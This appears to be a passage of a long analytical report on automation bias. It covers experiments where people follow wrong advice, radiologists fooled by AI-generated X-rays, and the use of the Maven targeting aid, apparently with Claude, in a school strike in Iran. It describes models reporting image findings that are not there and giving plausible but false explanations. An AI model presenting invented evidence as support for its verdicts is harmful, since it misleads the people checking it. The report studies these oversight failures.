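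It is also unsettled whether more automation makes the problem worse. In the first experiment, one version of the aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and a third carried out the actions once the student agreed. Of the 14 students in each group, six, seven and five respectively followed the wrong diagnosis, which is no meaningful difference. Manzey and colleagues describe two other studies that did find a difference. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots wrong advice about ice on the aircraft, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave people wrong advice in a command-and-control task. In both, people performed worse than those without an aid, and worst when the aid recommended a specific action. With such small groups, the life-support experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

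### How far the rates apply outside the laboratory

To detect a wrong picture from evidence, a supervisor has to look at the evidence, the evidence has to contradict the picture, and she has to take in the contradiction. Roughly,

detection rate = share who look × share of cases with a contradiction × share who take it in

In the experiments by Skitka and by Manzey's team, the gauges or readings always contradicted the wrong advice. If 90% of people looked at them and 70% of those took in what they saw (both figures are invented), they would detect 63% of the errors. A fully self-consistent display contains no contradiction to find, so the detection rate is zero however carefully people look. The laboratory rates therefore probably overstate how often supervisors would detect a false picture from the display alone.

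An outside check can bring the middle term back to 1, but it usually takes more effort than a click, so fewer people may attempt it. In the first life-support experiment, students opened about 98% of the necessary readings when two were enough, but completed about 91% of the necessary steps when they also had to intervene in the system to verify a fault. The students with the most automated aid left out the most steps on these difficult faults. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to send a voice message through a neighbouring battery, and the Vincennes's crew could have spent an hour retuning a radio. If the share who look falls to 30% in the invented example, the detection rate falls to 21%, even though the outside source is always right.

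Supervisors may also miss an error when outside evidence reaches them without their asking for it. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice about icing was wrong, but many still followed it. The A320 pilots on the false glide path did much better, perhaps because the runway lights showed the error more clearly than vibrations and control forces do.

Failures were also much more frequent in the laboratory than they are in most operational systems. Skitka's aid failed at 12 events in 100, and the life-support aid failed once in 19 faults. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of working with automation normally develop over months and years, but an experiment has to compress them into a few hours. A Patriot crew that has never seen its system mistake an aircraft for a missile is most like the students who had never seen the aid fail,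 and those students did worse than the ones who had.

Other differences favour real supervisors. The students knew only what the simulator showed and what their training had taught them about the simulated aircraft or capsule. An officer can also ask whether a display makes sense given what he knows about the world, as Petrov did. The experiments left out this outside check almost entirely. Such knowledge can also mislead, however, as the expectation of an attack did on the Vincennes.

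Most of these participants worked alone, but operations rooms have teams. Skitka tested whether a second person helps, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Overall, the students missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. The pairs did not do significantly better than the individuals, although two people who each missed 31% of events independently would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

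The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so the pairs did not have two full-time monitors. A parallel study with pairs of professional pilots found the same kinds of error, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. These results are consistent with what happened on the Gettysburg, where a large team gave little protection. They are less informative about a second person who has different information, as the operators on the frigate Sides did.

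Experience gives no clear protection. Almost all of Mosier's professional pilots accepted the false fire warning. However, Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Schriver and others (2008) in which experts paid more attention to the relevant signs when something had failed, and people who did so made more accurate decisions. Expertise may help people find a contradiction on the display, but it loses that advantage when the display is consistent.

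Higher stakes could make supervisors more careful. Mosier's pilots who felt more personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious pilots might have done both for other reasons. The students had little to lose. Skitka's took part for course credit, and those in the life-support experiments received 70 euros for completing the study. But danger also makes checking riskier. When a student paused to compare readings, the simulated oxygen level might drift out of range. A crew that believes a missile is approaching may think the same pause will kill them, and none of these experiments measured how that belief affects the error rate.

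## Experiments with people who receive wrong advice from AI

In 2022, about 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then read a message giving the verdict of a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. No real algorithm was involved, and the researchers had decided at random when the advice would be wrong, so the experiment shows how people treat advice they believe comes from AI, not how well any real AI system performs.

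### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 1,000 people in each country. The nine were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

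The message described the analyst or algorithm either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. Four of the eight kinds of advice were correct and the other four were wrong. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so it is not an error rate.

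Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the scale, and 16% for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

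The curve alone does not show that people in the middle made more mistakes, since they may also have accepted more good advice. Whether switching improved their answers is better evidence. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those with the least AI background improved their answer in only about half of their switches, as if they could not tell good advice from bad, while those with the most background did so in nearly 70%. However, few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

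Calling these switches automation bias is also questionable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept the advice of a well-tested algorithm, and nobody had told the participants that the advice was wrong half the time, so following it was reasonable for many of them even though it turned out to be a mistake.

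### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

In this study, Kahn and her co-authors defined an automation-bias error as switching to a wrong answer because the AI had recommended it. They counted such errors only in the five easier rounds, where the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to identify it.

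| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Errors, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated error rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |

The cadets made these errors less than half as often as the public on either measure. The last estimate is more useful because the 9.0% and 3.9% include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make the error.

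Even the higher rates probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because participants whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to give up. If people did about as well in these rounds as they did during practice, roughly 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it when the AI disagreed. These rough figures suggest that the gap between the two groups was wider than the published rates show.

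The reasons for the gap are less clear. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training, but the study did not test training; it compared two groups that also differed in other ways. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who are sure of what they see need advice less. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become familiar, and only 45% of those invited completed it. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

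Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human made little difference to either group. The cadets responded more to the claim about testing, switching nearly twice as often when the message described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside the experiment, it would be, if the claim were true. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, and the cadets could not find that out. The Patriot crews of 2003 were similarly uninformed about their software's errors.

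The study also reports that both groups were equally prone to *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, at about 45% of rounds in each group. For the public, that is 718 of 1,592 rounds. But the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count therefore probably includes many people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. Low rates of switching to wrong advice would then partly reflect a general tendency to stick with one's first answer, which protects people from bad advice but also stops them from using good advice.

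In the easier rounds, participants could discover that the advice was wrong by looking at the aircraft again. The harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden, came closer to a false but internally consistent picture. Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds from the error count because participants could not have verified the advice. This is fair to the participants, but it means the main result covers only cases in which they could see evidence against the advice.

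### Radiologists and falsified images

The aircraft pictures were genuine and only the advice was false. In a falsified medical image, the evidence itself is wrong, so a radiologist who reads it skilfully can reach a wrong diagnosis through sound reasoning. Experiments with such images come closer to testing a self-consistent false picture than any experiment on air defence, although many of the images contained small flaws that a careful reader could find.

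The first well-known test was Mirsky and colleagues' *CT-GAN* (2019). Three radiologists diagnosed 80 lung scans without knowing that some of them had false cancers added or real ones removed. They then learned about the tampering and looked for it in 20 more scans, half of them altered. They spent about ten minutes on each scan, far longer than any of the air-defence crews had. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) summarises the results:

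| | Misdiagnosed before the warning | Misdiagnosed after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a false cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Scans with a real cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

The warning helped much more with added cancers than with removed ones. One likely reason is that an added cancer gives a suspicious radiologist something to examine, while a removed one leaves only healthy-looking tissue. The crew of the Gettysburg had a similar difficulty with friendly symbols that were missing from the display. But each rate after the warning is based on only 15 judgements, from three radiologists reading five scans. The rates also cover only altered scans, so they do not show how many genuine scans the warned radiologists wrongly rejected.

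Mirsky and colleagues also ran the scans through an AI program for lung-cancer screening. Before the warning trial, it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered. A radiologist who had used this program for a second opinion would have received the same wrong diagnosis she had made, because it analyzed the same altered file she had read.

Since then, general-purpose AI models have become able to produce whole X-rays. In 2025, Mickael Tordjman and his colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. The radiologists first assessed the quality of 154 X-rays and made diagnoses, without knowing that 77 of the images were fakes made with ChatGPT. Ten of the 17 did not notice that any of the images were AI-generated.

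The 41% is a share of the radiologists, not of the fake images they caught, according to the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. After the warning, the radiologists sorted real images from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because the 41% does not measure accuracy, the difference between the two figures is not the effect of the warning. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience.

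The researchers also asked four AI models to sort the images. GPT-4o, which had produced the fakes, scored 85%, GPT-5 scored 83%, and the other two scored below 60%. The best models were about as good as the better radiologists, but none of them caught every fake.

### Hits and false alarms

An accuracy of 75% could come from readers who caught half of the fakes and accepted every real image, or from readers who caught every fake and rejected half of the real images. The two groups would be very different safeguards. A few studies report accuracy on fake and real images separately.

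Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists 320 real and 1,280 AI-generated chest X-rays, one at a time, and asked which were synthetic (*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*). In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists did the same with images from earlier generators. A study of pituitary tumours, *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, tested two neuroradiologists on magnetic resonance images.

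| Study | Fakes identified | Real images called fake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eyes Tell the Truth* | 74% | 14% | 60 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 45.0% | 7.6% | 37 points |
| Pituitary tumour study | 19.3% | 16.7% | 3 points |

The difference measures how well the readers could tell the images apart. A reader who guessed would call real and fake images synthetic equally often, so the difference would be zero. The two neuroradiologists scored close to zero. They labelled most images as real, whether they were real or fake, so in a hospital with few fakes they would have been right about most images and still have missed four out of five fakes.

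Other results vary just as widely. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists who were willing to say which image was synthetic were right 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. In *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), six readers of dental X-rays reached 68.5% accuracy, but when their answers were weighted by certainty, they counted 38.9% of the real images as synthetic. Those readers caught many fakes, but distrusting that many genuine X-rays would make a dentist's work very difficult.

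The studies show that no single detection rate applies to experts looking at false images. *Eyes Tell the Truth* concluded in March 2025 that radiologists could almost always recognise synthetic X-rays. Sixteen months later, the radiologists in Wang's study missed more than half of the fakes from newer generators. The studies used different body parts, image generators and tasks, so they do not show a clear trend over time.

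False alarms matter most when fakes are rare. If 10 in 10,000 X-rays were fake and radiologists performed as they did in Wang's study, they would catch four or five fakes and wrongly flag about 760 real images. Only about one in 170 flagged images would be fake, and a hospital would soon stop acting on such warnings. In the study, 80% of the images were fake, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how suspicious the readers were. Radiologists who almost never see a fake might raise fewer false alarms, but they would probably catch fewer fakes too.

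The same radiologists did much better when they could compare the fake with a real image. Wang's team took some of the fakes that each reader had missed and showed each one beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The readers now picked out the fake 79% of the time for one image generator and 84% for the other, with individual results ranging from 61% to 98%. Guessing would have given 50%. The fakes had visible flaws, but readers found them hard to recognise without a real image beside them.

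In this comparison, the readers also knew that one of the two images was certainly false, which a supervisor usually does not know. They only had to decide which image to suspect. A warning also gives readers some reason for suspicion, so results from warned readers are a poor guide to how often unsuspecting readers would notice a false image.

Combining the judgments of several readers may also help. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, accuracy rose to 96.7% when the radiologists voted. Skitka's pairs of students gained almost nothing from a second person, but the second student had other work to do, whereas each radiologist examined the image. Voting works when people make different mistakes. It cannot help when a false image has no flaw that anyone can find, because everyone is then judging from the same false evidence.

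In a real hospital, a doctor could check the image against other evidence. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends checking where an image from outside the hospital came from and whether it fits the patient's history before acting on it. Both checks use evidence independent of the image, as long as the history did not come from that image. Wang's readers also received each patient's age, sex and main finding, but the fakes matched these details, so comparing them revealed no contradiction. An earlier scan from another hospital, or a new scan, could have shown that a cancer had appeared or disappeared too suddenly to be real.

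### When the model also supplies the reasons

In the older laboratory studies, the aid gave a verdict and the person found the evidence on gauges or readings that the aid did not control. A language model can produce both the verdict and the evidence. A doctor who asks one about an X-ray may receive a diagnosis and a description of the shadows that support it, and an officer may receive a threat assessment with a paragraph of reasons. These reasons look like evidence, but they are not an outside check if they come from the same model and data as the verdict.

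An AI's descriptions of data may be inaccurate. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, distinguishes between fake images and real images that a model misreads. It summarises a test by Huppertz and others of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. Across 412 responses to 206 real clinical images, the model reported findings that were not in the image 258 times. Its first diagnosis was right for 8.3% of the images without clinical context and 29.1% with it.

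In another test of GPT-4V that the review describes, on 230 images from an emergency department, the model was good at recognising the type of scan but identified the disease correctly only 35.2% of the time. A correct opening sentence about the scan type would therefore have been a poor reason to trust the diagnosis that followed. Newer models may do much better, so these rates should not be applied to them. After diagnosing pneumonia, a model can go on to mention a patch of inflamed lung because such patches usually accompany that diagnosis in the reports it was trained on. The test did not establish how many of the 258 invented findings arose this way, or how many supported the model's diagnosis.

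Clinical context improves the model's answers, but a doctor might treat an answer as an independent reading of the image when it partly repeats the referral note. If the note is wrong, the model's agreement with it is much weaker evidence than it seems.

An explanation's value depends on what its reader can do with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's verdicts are right 90% of the time. Its explanations sound convincing in 95% of the cases where the verdict is right and 80% of those where it is wrong. Each explanation also names a feature that the supervisor could check at the source. That feature is present in 95% of the cases where the verdict is right, but only 20% of those where it is wrong.

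| What the supervisor learns | Probability that the verdict is right |
|---|---|
| The verdict alone | 90% |
| The explanation sounds convincing | 91% |
| The explanation sounds unconvincing | 69% |
| The named feature is there | 98% |
| The named feature is missing | 36% |

A convincing explanation hardly changes the probability that the advice is right, because the model produces one nearly as often when it is wrong. A bad explanation is more informative, so reading explanations is worthwhile if even a fluent model sometimes gives a bad one when it is wrong. But most of the benefit comes from checking the actual situation, using the explanation to decide where an error might show.

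In the aircraft task, such a guide might have been the message "hostile, because the tail is square". Participants could then have looked straight at the tail instead of comparing three features in a few seconds. An explanation that the aircraft "matches the overall profile of an enemy fighter" would have given them nothing to look for, but it might still have increased their trust.

Explanations can help people reject wrong advice from AI if they make the advice easier to check, but they can do harm if people rely on them instead of checking. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to engage critically with an algorithm's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to understand, can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among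 people who know little about AI.

The experiments with cadets and radiologists do not show how large either effect would be in an operations room. The message in the aircraft task gave a verdict and a line about testing but no reasons, and the radiologists judged images without reading a model's argument for a diagnosis. Professionals who receive a wrong answer with a page of plausible reasoning might make more errors than the cadets did, or fewer if the reasoning contains a claim they know to be false. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors today are often plausible but false output rather than obvious failures, which makes the possibility of more errors the more worrying one.

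Asking a second model is a partial remedy. It may correctly read a genuine image that the first model misread, but if the image is false, both models will be wrong even if they describe it accurately, as the radiologists and the screening program were in 2019.

The same limit applies to honest explanations. Suppose a model had advised the crew of the misaligned launcher near Tehran, and had explained that the target was approaching from the southwest, the direction from which the crew expected an attack. If the crew had checked this explanation against the display, they would have found that it matched and become more confident in a false picture.

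## AI decision aids in military use

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. American target records still listed the site as a military facility. The staff who prepared the strikes used the Maven Smart System, an AI decision aid from the American company Palantir. Unlike the crews in the air-defence cases, they were not responding to an apparent incoming attack, and much of the evidence that the record was wrong was public.

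### What a Maven user can still see

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines military decision aids of this kind by six functions. The aids take in many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user, let users build their own displays, automate steps in carrying out a decision, share data with other units, and connect directly to older military systems. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. It now merges more than 150 sources, according to i24NEWS's *كيف قُصفت مدرسة في إيران؟* ("How was a school in Iran bombed?").

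The last column of this table is an inference from those functions, not a description of Maven's actual screens:

| What the aid does | What the user receives | What the user would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detects objects in imagery | A marked object or point of interest | The image itself |
| Merges reports | One entry for a site or unit | The separate reports, with their dates and origins |
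| Ranks and recommends | A priority and a unit that could strike | The entry, and the reasons for the ranking |
| Summarises | A short text | The documents, including any the summary left out |
| Sends orders after a person approves | A target assignment in the artillery's own computer | Everything above |

When software marks a vehicle in a photograph, the user can check the photograph. A fixed site that an analyst classified years ago is harder to check, because the user sees only the classification, and the evidence for or against it may be in a system that Maven doesn't read.

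A large number of sources can make a wrong picture look well supported. Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has described a soldier who suspects a house because a black pickup is parked nearby. The soldier asks an AI system for supporting evidence and gets 15,000 items within seconds, yet the house may still be the wrong target. The example comes from *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی برای فرضیات*, published by Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet with an obvious interest in discrediting American targeting, but the reasoning is sound. A huge database will contain supporting items for almost any house, so finding them barely changes the probability that this one is military. Many of the items may also repeat a single original report.

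### A thousand targets in a day

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in 2020, without much success. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that by 2022 the corps needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender also use data and software to support military decisions, though they differ substantially from Maven.

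*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every three minutes over the month. Many people worked in parallel and had prepared targets in advance, so these intervals don't measure how long each decision took. The staffing figures are a better measure of the change. If 20 people handle the same number of targets as 2,000 did, each target gets a hundredth of the working hours. Much of the lost time was probably spent copying data between documents, but those hours also gave people chances to notice that something looked wrong.

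Accounts differ on AI's role in choosing the targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account says that the software approved a strike.

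### The school at Minab

The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target because it once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to Just Security. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade. Nobody has published the display the planners saw, but press accounts of the inquiry indicate that the target record still listed the site as military.

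| Evidence that the site was a school | Where it was | Could the planners reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separating walls by 2017; a football pitch and painted walls by 2018 | Commercial satellite images | Yes |
| An analyst's note of 2019 that the site had changed | An intelligence tool with no link to the target database | Only if they knew to search that tool |
| The school's website and Iranian business listings | The internet | Yes |
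| Review by a specialist in preventing civilian harm | A Centcom team that cuts had reduced from ten people to one | Barely; nobody from the team reviewed the site |

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, the walls and the pitch were already there by then, and staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating the main database. So old imagery alone can't explain the error, unless the pictures were too poor to show the walls and the pitch or nobody looked at them closely.

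The time available is also hard to state as one figure. The military had years to correct the record, but Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts Bloomberg's finding that Maven had cut much of the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an extensive opening assault had left staff less time to finalise targets.

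Whether this false picture was internally consistent depends on which anonymous sources are right. Bloomberg's sources said that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence, which suggests that they took the absence of a flag as reassurance. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), however, CNN's sources said that the targeting platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of a record. In a database full of old records, such an alert would not single out the school, but it would still be a reason to look at a recent image.

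### Stale data and model error

There is strong public evidence that an American missile hit the school, because weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Satellite images show that the site had changed. The explanations for the targeting error come mostly from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. In October 2026 the Pentagon said that the investigation was continuing, while other officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

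None of these accounts establishes that an AI model misidentified the school. The known error is *stale data*, a record that was once right, or at least plausible, and that nobody corrected. A *model error* would be, for example, software labeling a current picture of a playground as a parade ground. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that military AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on file.

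The claims that humans were to blame and that staff relied too much on AI are therefore compatible. Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If the planners thought that the software was checking the records, and the company thought that the military was, nobody was checking them. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake when they assumed that their IFF would reveal any friendly aircraft.

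After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. The functions could catch a similar case only if they can access the database that holds the contrary note or compare the record with a recent image.

Model errors remain possible, though no published inquiry has tied one to this strike. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do badly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. Such a model can produce confident wrong answers without any sign of a fault. A user could catch an error by opening the image, if the error is visible to a person and the queue leaves time to look.

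### How far the air-defence lessons carry over

The Patriot crew thought that waiting might kill them. A planner who doubts that a fixed building is a valid target can usually postpone the strike with little harm, because the building will still be there the next day. This makes an outside check much more practical than it was in the Tornado case.

But planners make many more decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that one entry in 500 on a target list is a civilian building, and that reviewers catch nine out of ten of these. A list of 13,000 targets would contain 26 such entries, and reviewers would miss two or three. An air-defence crew with the same skill might meet one false track in a war. The calculation assumes that the reviewers' chances of catching each error are independent. If the evidence about all 26 buildings is in the same unlinked database, they may catch none.

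An error in a shared model or database can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a failed transponder affects only one aircraft. A wrong classification in a database reaches every command that draws on it, and a model that tends to miss schools has the same flaw for every user.

Bad records also give fewer signs of trouble than bad sensors do. The Gettysburg's sailors had seen spiral tracks and a data link that kept failing, but an outdated record looks the same as a current one unless the display shows when someone last verified it.

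In the same war, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March, about 20 minutes after a loudspeaker announced an "all clear". Neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone, and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report obtained by AP and described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The situation picture was wrong because the drone was missing from it. Soldiers had warned that the building was vulnerable, but the published account mentions no other source that could have shown them this drone. There seems to have been no outside evidence to use, unlike at Minab, where there was plenty and nobody used it. Nothing in the account suggests that AI played a part at Port Shuaiba.

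Some lessons from other settings hold in military use as a matter of logic. For example, a copied report does not confirm the original in a targeting cell any more than it does elsewhere. The laboratory finding that busy people check an aid less when it has usually been right probably applies too, and it fits what officials have said about Centcom's reliance on Maven. Nobody has published a count of errors caught and missed, so how often planners miss a wrong entry is still conjecture. It is also unknown whether summaries written by a language model make such errors harder or easier to find.

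### What a human decision is worth

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, defended the use of AI in March 2026 by saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The best argument for his position is that a person can know things the system does not. Petrov used such knowledge when he doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. ARI wants a legal minimum of human involvement for a related reason. A person is the last fail-safe if a model fails without warning in conditions outside its training.

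ARI also thinks that this fail-safe often exists only on paper, because automation bias and very short decision times turn supervision into "rubber-stamping". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the problem starts earlier, because the aid shapes a decision before any person sees it. An officer who has to choose between three ways of striking a site is no longer deciding whether it is a legitimate target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. This goal gives staff little reason to slow down.

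Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that having a person in the loop creates a false sense of security and is not a safeguard in itself. She argues that good results depend on testing, training and the design of the whole organisation. She points out that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle better than they can.

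Cooper's supporters can answer the charge of rubber-stamping by pointing to errors made with slower methods. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the mistaken NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which large staffs and rigorous procedures failed to prevent. People were also responsible for the wrong label at Minab, years before this war. That is a fair defence of the software, but it does not support the claim that human approval is a safeguard, because people kept the final decision at Minab and the missiles still hit a school.

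Kahn replies to the sceptics that approval can be more than a formality, because armed forces control training, equipment testing and procedures more closely than most companies can. The sceptics can answer that the Pentagon has been weakening some of the conditions she relies on. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Kahn could fairly say that this supports her argument, since a rule requiring only a human signature would not have changed what happened at Minab.

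Her catapult example has limits. Engineers can test a launch repeatedly and see at once whether it worked, but a target label comes with no such proof, and the person who approves it may learn that it was wrong only after the strike. Cooper's side is right, at least, that someone outside the system has to be able to question the label.

ARI proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. With those limits, the law would have made little difference in the cases so far. Patriot in automatic mode would probably be exempt. People made the decision to fire aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg and, by Iran's account, at the launcher near Tehran. At Minab, five more seconds with the same record would not have revealed the school, but a recent photograph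 could have.

### What the rules require of the human

The main American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It also calls for realistic testing of the weapons and adequate training for their users.

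Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the Iran war had begun, still treat the directive as the principal policy on lethal autonomy. They object that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They want it to require a careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and a named person accountable for each engagement. Kahn reads the American approach more broadly and writes that the phrase about human judgement covers the full range of systems where the military might use AI. The two views are largely compatible, because a general commitment to human judgement can apply to Maven even if the directive's detailed requirements for weapons do not.

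The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. American targeting doctrine also includes target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, this step is optional, and it is unclear whether Centcom used it before the strike.

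According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an Army manual allows Patriot air defence crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but lets them choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The rule that applies therefore depends on how the system labels the target. In 2003 the system labelled a friendly Tornado aircraft an anti-radiation missile. The same error today would put the aircraft in the category where crews may let the system fire automatically.

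In section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Draft defence bills for the following year would require the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report. None of the rules described here expressly requires the military to show its own people a false but consistent picture and count how many notice. A commander could include such a test in the training that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapon operators, but the directive does not require this, and it does not cover the planners who work with Maven.

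## Training, displays and cross-checks meant to expose a false picture

No rule requires armed forces to show their own crews false pictures, but psychologists have done something similar with students by exposing them to a diagnostic aid's failures during practice. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 engineering students in an earlier version of the life-support experiment described above (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008).

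### Failures planted in training

All the students had heard that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten practice faults. In the later test, it handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis of the last.

| | Practised with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported nothing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
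| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone did little. But the warned students learned almost as much from missing one fault during the test as the others had learned from the special training. Students can safely learn this way in a simulator, but in an operations room the first missed fault may lead to a shootdown.

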